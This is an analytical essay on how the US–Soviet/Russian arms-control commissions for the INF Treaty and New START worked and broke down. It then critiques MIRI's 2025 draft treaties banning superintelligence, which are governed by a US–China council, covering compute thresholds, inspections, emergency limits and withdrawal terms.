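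The commission met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November, with delegations from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016). The United States and Russia raised their complaints and made no progress. Russia evidently deployed the missile the following month. The commission had taken up the subject after the tests were complete and only weeks before deployment, when Moscow would have had much more to lose by retreating than in 2013.

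An earlier meeting might still have failed, because Russia denied the charge in every other setting. But Podvig and Woolf argue that staying outside the commission for so long hindered a constructive discussion. The United States gave up little by asking for a session, since a Russian refusal would have strengthened the US case.

### What Washington held back

The United States told Russia which companies had built the missile and launcher, Russia's internal designation for the launcher's chassis and the coordinates of tests. For several years, however, it did not formally name the missile or describe exactly how the violation had occurred. It identified the missile as the 9M729 only in late 2017 and publicly explained the two sets of tests a year later. Podvig and Woolf write that it never released the evidence that the two sets of missiles were identical, although it shared that evidence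 with some NATO allies.

Coats said caution was warranted because Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. The secrecy also made it easier for Russia to deny the violation by saying that it did not know which missile the Americans meant, though Podvig and Woolf think it virtually certain that Russia knew.

Russia denied for more than four years that the 9M729 missile existed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). When Washington published the missile's name, Russia acknowledged it but said that it could not reach the banned range. Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said in November 2018 that Russia had tested the missile to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. Naming the missile had therefore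 narrowed the dispute to its range, which the commission could most usefully have discussed from the start.

Russia had three complaints of its own. It objected to the intermediate-range target missiles that the United States used in missile defence tests, and to armed drones, which it regarded as a kind of cruise missile. It also objected to the MK-41 launchers that the United States had installed on land in Romania for missile defence interceptors. The US Navy fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from MK-41 launchers at sea, so Russia argued that the land-based ones could fire them too. The United States denied all three complaints. Russia had raised the complaints about target missiles and drones by about 2001, so it did not invent them to answer the accusation about the 9M729.

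### The end of the INF Treaty

In December 2017 the Trump administration announced research into a new ground-launched missile and economic measures against organizations that had helped build the 9M729. The treaty allowed such research, and the administration promised to stop both if Russia complied. TASS's *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC's meeting on INF Treaty* (2017) reported Ryabkov's warning that the measures might derail the SVC's next session. The session took place days later, from 12 to 14 December. The participants agreed that the treaty was important, but Russia still denied any violation.

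On 20 October 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He cited the Russian violation and the fact that China, which was building up its own intermediate-range missiles, was not a party. In December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach" and gave it 60 days to comply.

American and Russian officials met once more in Geneva on 15 January 2019. Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly to a banned range, if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, said an inspection could not establish how far the missile could fly.

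Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press. It said the 9M729 was longer than a similar legal missile only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. NATO countries stayed away and called the display a publicity event.

The refusal was reasonable on technical grounds, because it is hard to judge a missile's range when it is standing still. But the offer linked the two main complaints, and the United States could have asked for better evidence, such as data from the disputed tests. Instead, it gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and suspended its obligations. Russia suspended its own the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

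The deadlock had favoured Russia, which was deploying a banned missile while the United States complied. Coats said Moscow intended this. But Defense Secretary James Mattis had written in early 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. Withdrawal ended the American disadvantage by lifting the ban for both sides, which also made Russia's missile legal.

### Three explanations compared

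The RS-24 and 9M729 cases are difficult to compare because they differed in so many ways. In the RS-24 dispute in 2007, both governments wanted a settlement, agreed on the basic facts and had inspections running. None of this was true in the 9M729 dispute. Earlier disputes help show which of these differences explain why only one case was settled.

Podvig and Woolf give most weight to political will, meaning each government's commitment to arms control as a way of handling its security problems. This explanation can become circular, since it is easy to infer a lack of will from the failure of a negotiation. But the INF case had other signs of weak commitment. Russia had expressed reservations about the treaty before the dispute, and Trump wanted missiles to match China's. The Obama administration was more committed to the treaty, but apparently wanted Russia to admit a violation, even an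 accidental one, before the two sides could discuss a remedy. The RS-24 settlement did not require such an admission.

A government can make a deal of this kind without being enthusiastic about arms control, as long as it prefers the particular settlement to a dispute. George W. Bush's administration accepted the red section five years after it had left the ABM Treaty.

**Agreed facts** also made the RS-24 easier to handle. Russia had announced the missile, so the delegations could go straight to markings and photographs. With the 9M729, they never agreed on which missile had flown from the fixed launcher, so they could not design a remedy. But agreed facts were not enough to settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Both sides knew its location for six years before Moscow agreed to dismantle it. Agreement on facts also depends partly on political will, since Russia chose to declare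 the RS-24 and conceal the 9M729, and the United States chose how much intelligence to share.

The RS-24 settlement could not have worked without inspections, because a red section is useful only if someone is at the factory gate to see it. But continuing the INF Treaty's inspections past 2001 would not necessarily have saved the treaty. The parties had designed them to confirm the destruction of old missiles, not to measure the range of new ones, and the treaty defined the range of a cruise missile rather vaguely. Its permanent monitors had watched only one factory in each country. Inspectors with the same powers in 2010 might have found nothing illegal.

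Inspections probably mattered more by giving the commissions regular work. The JCIC held its 30th and 31st sessions within seven months in 2007, and its members already had a way of discussing canisters and paint when the RS-24 appeared. The SVC did not hold its 30th session until 2016, when it met to discuss an accusation that both governments had been arguing over in public for two years.

Of the three, political will has the most support. But a willing government also needs a solution it can accept, and one was harder to find for the 9M729 than for the RS-24. The United States could let Russia keep the RS-24 because START still limited the total number of warheads. The INF Treaty banned an entire class of missiles, so if the 9M729 belonged to that class, as the United States claimed, Russia could comply only by giving it up.

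## The New START commission and its end, 2011 to 2026

After the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, New START was the only treaty still limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) met regularly and had inspections to oversee, unlike the INF commission in its last years. The BCC settled many technical questions, even while the two governments were in open conflict over Crimea. It stopped working in 2022, when Russia postponed a session at a day's notice and then refused to meet.

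### The commission's powers

The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, after more than 20 hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Senators insisted that the administration seek a further agreement on shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. Thomas DiNanno, an American official, recalled this demand in a 2026 speech, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and said that successive administrations had tried and failed to reach such an agreement.

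The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments could extend it for up to five more. President Joe Biden could use this option in 2021 without another Senate vote because it was in the treaty's text.

According to the State Department, the BCC normally had to meet at least twice a year and could resolve compliance questions, agree on measures to make the treaty work better, and settle whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon. It could also change the treaty's protocol without the Senate's approval if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Congress and the Clinton administration had quarrelled over a similar distinction in the 1990s.

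The delegations used this power cautiously. In October 2015 they replaced one sentence of the protocol to give themselves the first 120 days of each year to discuss exchanges of missile-test data. Two years later they changed the dates of a routine data update so that its figures would stop at 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect. Senators would probably have had little reason to object to either change.

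The BCC's power over new weapons was limited. Either government could ask it to consider whether a weapon fell under the treaty, but the other did not have to agree that it did. Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, and a nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon. DiNanno complained in 2026 that New START had constrained neither. The Russian delegation replied that covering them would have required a full renegotiation of the treaty. Without an agreement, the weapons stayed outside the limits. This suited Russia, as the lack of agreement over the SS-19 had suited the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

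### Test data and seals

The BCC's first session, in 2011, lasted 12 days and dealt with technical issues, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The commission regularly discussed telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Article IX provided for the two sides to exchange telemetry "by mutual agreement" and in equal amounts, for up to five launches a year. The BCC had to set the number of launches each year, and if it made no decision, neither side received the other's data.

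In February 2013 the Bilateral Consultative Commission adopted almost the same text as in 2012, again for one launch each. *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) shows the heads of delegation, John Ordway and Vladimir Leontyev, signing it in Geneva on 19 February, the last day of a two-week session. Either government could have kept the number that low, since neither could make the other share more than it wished.

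Exchanging even one telemetry recording took a lot of preparation. The delegations signed eight formal agreements between 2012 and 2017, beginning with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1 On Procedures for Conducting Demonstrations of Recording Media* (2012). Three of the first four concerned telemetry. One specified which part of the flight the data had to cover, normally from first-stage ignition to the command that released the part carrying the warheads. Another let each side buy the other's playback equipment. Russia offered a device from a St Petersburg company, and the United States offered one from a Maryland company, with a keyboard, a mouse and two cables.

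The agreement on tamper-detection equipment, of 21 September 2012, solved a problem of mutual suspicion. Inspectors used radiation detectors, which they stored in sealed containers. They wanted to be sure that nobody had opened the containers between visits, while the host country had to be sure that any equipment for checking the seals did nothing else. The delegations agreed on these rules:

- The visitors could bring their own equipment for applying and checking seals, but only makes and types that both countries could buy commercially.
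- The host had 30 days to accept or refuse each item, and had to explain a refusal.
- The visitors could use the equipment only where they entered the country, with an escort present, and had to take it away when they left.
- If a seal showed tampering, the team leader gave the escort the data before leaving, and the two governments took up the matter in the BCC or by other agreed means.

Both governments therefore had to consent at almost every step, down to the model of the device. This worked because each country was both host and visitor, and a government that refused equipment without good reason could expect the same treatment.

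The BCC kept working when relations worsened. On 28 February 2014, while Russian forces were seizing Crimea, the delegations signed an agreement on inspecting American Trident missiles. The Americans covered the front of a missile while Russian inspectors counted its warheads. The agreement let the inspectors check that the cover's height was within three centimetres of an agreed figure.

The following week an unnamed official in the Russian defence ministry said Russia would halt inspections, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. In May the US House of Representatives voted to bar the Pentagon from spending its 2015 funds on carrying out the treaty. The commission kept meeting despite both threats, and by October 2018 it had held 16 sessions, an average of two a year.

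But officials still had to negotiate over meetings that the protocol already required. In July 2017 two senior diplomats, Thomas Shannon and Sergey Ryabkov, committed their governments to future BCC sessions and promised to exchange proposed dates, according to Defense Daily's *U.S., Russia Commit To Further New START Commission Meetings*. The next session took place that October.

### The converted tubes and bombers

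The most serious complaint the BCC left unsettled was Russia's, about the conversion of US weapons. New START let a country remove a weapon from the count by destroying it or by converting it so that it no longer had a nuclear role. Conversion was useful to the United States, which wanted to keep its submarines and bombers in service. It is harder to verify than destruction, because a converted missile tube is still in the submarine and a converted bomber can still fly. The other side has to be satisfied that the change would be hard to reverse.

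In April 2014 the Pentagon announced that it would convert 56 missile tubes, four on each submarine, and remove the nuclear capability of 30 B-52 bombers. By NTI's figures, the United States had 952 launchers and bombers that March and had to cut 152 to reach the limit of 800 by February 2018. The planned conversions accounted for 86 of those cuts. Russia later argued that the converted tubes and bombers still counted. If they did, an American force close to the limit would have been far above it.

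Each side had to exhibit the first converted item of each type, and inspectors could visit to confirm later conversions. Russia could therefore see the results but could not impose its judgment on them, and in the meantime the United States stopped counting the weapons. As in the dispute over the radar at Thule, the default outcome favoured Washington.

The BCC's discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how close the two sides came to a remedy. But Russia evidently found the situation tolerable for some time. It could have made its agreement to the 2021 extension conditional on a settlement, but its Foreign Ministry welcomed the extension and noted that the treaty would continue "without any amendments or additions".

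The complaint became more prominent later. In February 2023 Russia's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "seriously violating" the treaty's numerical limits, probably referring to the conversions. Three years later, Russia's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva listed the war in Ukraine, American missile defences and then the conversions among its reasons for suspending the treaty. The conversions do not seem to have caused the breakdown, but the unresolved complaint gave Moscow a legal argument when it wanted to suspend the treaty.

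### How inspections and meetings stopped

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia last gave notice of a visit on 25 February 2020. The State Department said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the United States and its allies had imposed sanctions.

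On 8 August 2022 Russia notified the United States that it was temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection. The treaty's protocol allowed exemptions in "exceptional cases". The Russian Foreign Ministry said that American allies had closed their airspace to the aircraft carrying its inspectors and that transit countries had tightened their visa rules, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles. It also cited the pandemic. It called the treaty very important and promised to cancel the exemption immediately once the two sides had solved these problems.

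The complaint about flights was plausible, and a joint commission was a good place to deal with it, since START's commission had made agreements about inspectors' aircraft. The two governments scheduled a BCC session in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December to discuss resuming inspections. Russia postponed it on 28 November, and neither side gave a reason, according to NTI. If Russia had mainly wanted fair travel arrangements, it would have had good reason to attend.

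On 31 January 2023 the State Department announced that Russia was not complying with New START because it was refusing inspections. Three days later NATO's governments added that Russia had refused to convene the BCC "within the treaty-established timeframe". The BCC could not have found Russia noncompliant, because Russia would have had to attend and agree that it was at fault.

President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation. He said that NATO wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and get access to its nuclear sites. Before any return to the treaty, he wanted to know how the French and British arsenals would be counted. A commission of two delegations in Geneva could not have settled these matters.

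Putin stressed that Russia was not withdrawing. The treaty's main text had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid", and Russia maintained that American actions were a material breach. There was no arbiter, so each government acted on its own view.

Suspending the treaty let Russia keep the parts it still wanted. It said it would observe the limits on warheads and launchers and give notice of missile tests, but it stopped providing the data and notifications that helped the United States check Russian forces. In response, the United States withheld its own data update on 30 March 2023. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications about the status and location of its weapons and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

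They also stopped providing telemetry. Here the State Department could point out that the BCC had to agree on the number of launches covered, and that Russia had refused to meet. That refusal had ended the exchange without Russia having to vote against it or give a reason.

### Staying away as a veto

The right to call a session and raise an embarrassing subject is of little use if the other delegation does not come. A government can block a single proposal by attending and refusing it, but staying away blocks the whole agenda, including items it would have accepted. It also lets the government avoid defending itself, as Russia did in Cairo, whereas Soviet delegates had faced years of questions about the Krasnoyarsk radar.

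A stricter rule on convening sessions would probably not have changed this. Under START, a government that received a request for a session had 14 days to reply, and the session had to open no later than 30 days after the proposed date, according to the State Department. New START had a time limit too, since NATO accused Russia of missing it. The limit was useful as evidence that Russia had committed a specific breach and was not just reluctant to talk. A shorter limit would have let Washington make its accusation earlier, but it would not have brought Russia to a meeting.

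The negotiators could in theory have penalized absence. Under the unused 1997 rules for the Standing Consultative Commission, an absent state's objection would have lapsed unless the state renewed it in writing. Neither Washington nor Moscow would likely have accepted that rule for a two-state commission. It was possible among five states, but between two it would let whichever government turned up decide alone, and each would fear that the other might exploit a quarrel over dates or visas.

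Changing the default outcome would have been more realistic. The telemetry decision could have carried over each year until the delegations agreed on a new number. They had chosen one launch each in both 2012 and 2013, so they would have given up little flexibility. An exemption from inspections could have lapsed after, say, 90 days unless the BCC renewed it. Russia would then have needed a session to keep its sites closed, whereas in 2022 the United States needed one to reopen them.

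Such rules might have mattered between August 2022 and February 2023, when Russia still said it was fully committed to the treaty and would have found it awkward to ignore an automatic obligation. Russia would have been unlikely to follow them after the suspension, since it also stopped updating its data twice a year and reporting changes in its forces, and those duties did not depend on any decision by the BCC.

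The United States also had little to bargain with. Its countermeasures denied Russia data and inspections it had already shown it could do without. In 1989 Washington could withhold a treaty that Gorbachev wanted, but Putin's main grievance in 2023 was Western support for Ukraine, which the American government was not going to give up in exchange for inspections.

### Expiry and what followed

The treaty's limits outlasted the commission. Both governments said they would keep observing them after the suspension, although without inspections neither could directly count the warheads on the other's missiles.

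In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called the idea "good", but his government did not take it up, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal understanding to observe the limits for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said any such extension would have to be formal.

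DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament the next day that the treaty could not legally be extended again. This did not answer Putin's proposal, which was for voluntary restraint. DiNanno's stronger argument was about China, which he said was on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 with no limits. He called a treaty with "only one nuclear power" inappropriate in these conditions. Russia replied that if talks went beyond two countries, Britain and France would have to take part. China has refused to join, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

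The commissions had been simple to run because they involved only two countries, but this had become an American objection to renewing the treaty. Any replacement that met both governments' demands would involve at least five states, each with its own reasons to block an agreement.

The American and Russian militaries then agreed to restore a high-level dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. On 23 February, American and Russian officials met in Geneva to discuss a multilateral treaty, and the Americans planned a similar meeting with Chinese officials the next day, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026). But six months after New START expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries as living without arms control.

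On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

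Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he pointed out that the three countries, with Britain and France, had held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He proposed that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiated a successor to New START. When he wrote, in December 2026, the United States was not negotiating with either Russia or China, and no joint commission had replaced the BCC.

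## A draft AI agreement governed by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published two draft treaties in late 2025. Both would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The first, from September, would create a council of 15 states that decides by majority. The second, from November, would create a council of only the United States and China, which would both have to agree to any decision, as in the US–Soviet arms control commissions.

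### Who wrote the drafts

The first draft, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft lists no authors, but MIRI's Technical Governance Team probably wrote most or all of it. Another page of the site, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, credits the team with putting the draft together, although MIRI's acknowledgements thank the team only for "help". Before the book came out, Aaron Scher, a member of the team, also gave a talk about the treaty "we've proposed", *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*.

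The second draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is by Scher and three colleagues from the same team. It keeps many of the earlier articles almost word for word, and the largest change is in who makes the decisions.

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | United States and China at first |
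| Ordinary council decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Assembly of all parties | Sets policy and elects ten council members | None |
| Medium-sized training runs | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless it extends the review | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Challenge inspections | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Amendments | No party may object | Consensus of the council |
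| Who pays | All parties | Council members |

In the September draft, the permanent members of the Security Council always have seats but no veto. If all 15 states voted, a majority of eight could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over both governments' objections.

### Why two governments instead of fifteen

Scher and colleagues do not discuss the 15-state council in their paper, but they give several reasons for putting the United States and China in charge. The main one is power, since the two countries do most of the world's frontier AI development and an agreement cannot work without them. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the others, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues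 want every country to join eventually and expect most to follow the two leaders, partly because only members could own large numbers of AI chips.

The paper also argues that a small council can change the rules faster, since fewer governments have to agree. The United States and China would each want to use their own intelligence services to check the other, so the draft supports separate verification by each country and requires the central staff to share everything with both. The paper cites the INF and START treaties as precedents for leaving verification to the parties. It compares the council with the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is a weaker parallel because that board is much larger and can decide by vote.

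In a separate post, Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison holds only if both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI.

Finally, they expect consensus to protect the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. Consensus would indeed stop either government from raising a limit alone, but it would also stop either from permanently lowering one alone, and a fixed limit becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. The ABM Treaty had the same problem with new technology.

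The September council would be better at overruling a government that was cheating, but it would be much harder to create, because Washington and Beijing would each have to accept one vote in 15 on the future of a technology they lead. The November draft is probably right that getting both to join required a veto. How much the veto would weaken the agreement depends on what happens by default when a decision is blocked.

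### A training run of 10²³ FLOP

Both drafts limit the computation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. They ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, require developers to get approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave training below 10²² unrestricted. The ban starts at 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed when the agreement began.

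These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 30 times as much as a run of 10²³ FLOP. By their figures, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete the smaller run in just over a day.

Suppose a French laboratory wants to train a new model with 10²³ FLOP under the November draft. Before starting, it must:

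- report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's central staff, with its training code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved;
- let the staff examine the data under supervision;
- use only training methods from an approved list;
- obtain written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, who must both be present at the data centre.

Either inspector can demand changes or refuse, and the run cannot begin if either refuses. The draft sets no deadline for an answer and no test for what counts as a good reason.

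Deadlock therefore favours caution, as intended. The September draft had a weaker safeguard, because it counted 30 days of silence from the agency as approval. The agency could extend its review as often as it liked, but a government could appeal against excessive delays.

An inspector might refuse to sign for commercial or political reasons. The United States and China have some protection, because each needs the other's signature for its own runs, much as each side in New START needed the other's consent to its inspection equipment. France would have no such leverage, and any complaint it made would go to a council made up of the two governments that had sent the inspectors.

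A quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs could stop all medium-sized training in every member country, though people could still use existing models and train small ones. The technical body could also exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But either council member could veto an exemption, and it is unclear whether an exempt training run would still need the inspectors' signatures.

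A deadlock that would have prevented a training run from starting could let it continue once it has begun. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can order a pause. But Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for pauses. Read literally, it would let Washington veto an order to pause an American run. Exempting pause orders from the veto would close this gap.

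### An emergency limit that lapses

The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change some rules immediately if waiting would create a security risk. These include the FLOP limits, the number of chips a person may own without monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. After 30 days, the old rule returns unless both the United States and China approve the change.

Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. Suppose researchers made a discovery of that size despite the agreement's research restrictions. A training run just under 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could then produce a model that would previously have taken about 7 × 10²² FLOP and required two signatures.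 To keep the same level of supervision, the Director-General would have to lower the approval threshold to about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

After 30 days, a government that wanted to exploit the discovery could refuse to extend the change. The threshold would return to 10²², and runs below it would again need no approval. The ban on certain research methods might still apply, but it would be hard to enforce on runs that nobody had to report.

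The lapse matters less for the upper limit. If the Director-General lowered the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ and China refused to extend the change, runs between those figures would become legal again, but each would still need an American signature. The United States could therefore enforce the lower limit by refusing to sign. It could not block small runs, unmonitored chips or research that needed little computing power in this way, so the emergency power matters most in those areas.

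It is also unclear whether a government would have to wait 30 days, because the general veto over the technical body might let it cancel an emergency limit on the first day. The draft's commentary supports this reading, since it describes the technical body's rapid decisions as subject to a veto by any council member.

The September draft gave the Director-General the same 30 days, but a majority of the council could then make the change permanent. A two-state council could achieve a similar result by reversing the default, so that an emergency limit stayed in force until both governments agreed to lift it.

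Governments could reasonably object that an official could impose a lasting restriction on a major industry, and that the rival government could keep it in place by doing nothing. Scher and colleagues themselves worry that "overzealous actors" might impose restrictions with little benefit. A longer period, perhaps six months, would reduce both risks and give the technical body time to test whether the danger was real.

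### An inspection that the suspect can block

The weakest part of the November draft is its treatment of challenge inspections, which allow inspectors to visit a suspected site at short notice. Any party can request one under Article X, but the council must approve it by consensus. Under Article III, the council consists of the United States and China, and a proposal fails if they do not agree. Neither article excludes a council member from decisions about its own territory, so each country could block inspections within its borders.

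Either the United States or China could also protect an ally from inspection. No other country could block one, so if Washington and Beijing agreed, they could order an inspection in Brazil or Germany, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours. The host could still object to particular inspectors, because it and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the team.

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, although that treaty has the opposite default. They call these inspections critical because, without a credible threat of detection, each side may fear that the other will cheat.

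The draft agreement supplements challenge inspections with other checks. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. American and Chinese officials can interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The draft also protects whistleblowers and, in language borrowed from the ABM Treaty, bans interference with national technical means. If both governments complied honestly, they would learn far more about each other's AI work than Washington and Moscow learned about each other's missiles in the 1970s.

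But continuous monitoring works only at sites that a government has declared. Challenge inspections are for sites it may have hidden, and hidden chips are harder to find than missile silos or a large radar. The paper estimates that intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. It is uncertain whether they could find one with 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult to find.

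Their own figures show why this matters:

| Hidden H100s | Days to reach 10²² FLOP | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 |

At the cited 2025 price, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million. A government could afford a cluster of that size, which might escape detection and reach the limit on legal training in 12 days. Training to that limit would not by itself produce a superintelligence, since companies had already trained dozens of models with more computing than that. It would still be a serious violation, and a government could repeat it or use the chips for forbidden research. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar could safely last six years, but a government could finish prohibited AI work before the council had agreed on what to ask.

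The nuclear treaties suggest a better rule. The INF Treaty gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections that it could use without the joint commission's permission. Scher and colleagues allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which happens to match the INF Treaty's first quota, but they make each one depend on the council.

The agreement could instead let the United States and China each demand a smaller number of challenge inspections in the other's territory without the other's consent. This would be harder to accept than the INF quota, which covered declared sites, because a challenge inspection might take foreign officials into a secret military facility. START's procedure for visits to suspect sites still required the consent of both the American and Soviet governments.

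### Disputes and the use of force

Article XI gives a government that has received a complaint 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the complaint, the council can examine the evidence and decide whether there was a violation. It can then demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions.

The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions. It doesn't define the word, but a formal finding that leads to sanctions must surely count. China would therefore have to agree to any finding against itself, as the Soviet Union would have had to in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The deadlines for replies are much shorter than any the SCC had, but the council has no deadline for its own decision, so a member could answer every complaint on time and still prevent a result.

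As in the nuclear treaties, each government could judge the other's compliance for itself, but its options for responding would be different. Article XII lets any party take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to start. These can include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it does not need the council's permission to act.

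The council reviews each action afterwards, but a council member could veto a finding against itself. An American president who suspected that China had a secret data centre would therefore need Beijing's consent to inspect it but could bomb it without that consent. Force is meant to be a last resort, and the short deadlines are meant to persuade governments to wait for a ruling. But letting the suspected country veto an inspection removes the most obvious peaceful way to find out whether the suspicion is true.

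The draft also forbids governments from treating a justified protective action as provocation or retaliating against it. A small country might have little choice but to comply. But it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting an attack on its own territory because an earlier treaty called such attacks legitimate, particularly if it denied violating the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence anyway and that clear rules make deterrence more effective. This is a fair argument for spelling out the threat, but it makes a reliable way of checking the facts even more important.

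### Leaving the agreement

A party can leave the November agreement if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", the phrase the ABM Treaty used. But it must give 12 months' notice, which is longer than the ABM Treaty or New START required.

The period is longer because, before it ends, the departing country must either hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. Other countries can still take protective actions against it after it leaves. The authors acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

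The terms might deter a small country. But a great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to destroy its AI industry first, and the council could not order it to comply while it still had a veto. Scher and colleagues recognize part of this problem, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The paper mentions stronger methods that are not in the draft. One is to build "killswitches" into the chips so that the United States and China could permanently shut down each other's clusters. Another is to make new chips stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. If those governments were the United States and China, the licences would amount to a two-state veto over AI, enforced by hardware. A government that left the agreement or stopped attending meetings would lose the use of its chips by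 default.

This would solve a problem that the nuclear commissions never solved, since neither side could disable the other's missiles when talks failed. But it would also give each government a way to cripple much of the other's economy during an unrelated crisis. In such a crisis, a killswitch would be more dangerous than a licence because it would act at once and permanently. The technology is also not ready. The paper relies on a 2024 estimate that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop, and reports no known significant progress since.

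A council member could cause trouble without leaving the agreement. Russia stayed in New START for months while refusing inspections and meetings. If China or the United States did the same here, medium-sized training runs would stop, because the inspectors would not sign. But challenge inspections would stop too, and emergency limits would lapse. The technical body might also be left without money or a Director-General, because the council adopts and pays its budget and fills the post. The SCC had no staff or budget of its own, so its members could revive it after a quarrel by sending their delegations back to Geneva.

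### More council members and the problem of Taiwan

Scher and colleagues expect that the council may later include other states with significant power or particular influence over AI, but they leave the choice of states to negotiation. The draft has no separate procedure for admitting them. Adding members would change the governance structure, which requires an amendment, so the United States and China would both have to agree.

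Each new member would get its own veto, a problem the 1990s agreements on START and missile defence also had when four former Soviet republics replaced one state. Another member would make it harder to approve inspections and extend emergency limits, but it would not affect the signatures for training runs, because Article IV names only American and Chinese inspectors. The council could avoid adding vetoes by inviting other countries to join its discussions without a vote, but this might not satisfy a country like France or India.

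Countries outside the council would have good reason to want more say, because the United States and China could amend the agreement without them, even to relax limits that protected everyone. The September draft would have let any party block an amendment. Under the November draft, a country that disliked a change could only recommend a different one, or leave the agreement and give up its large clusters.

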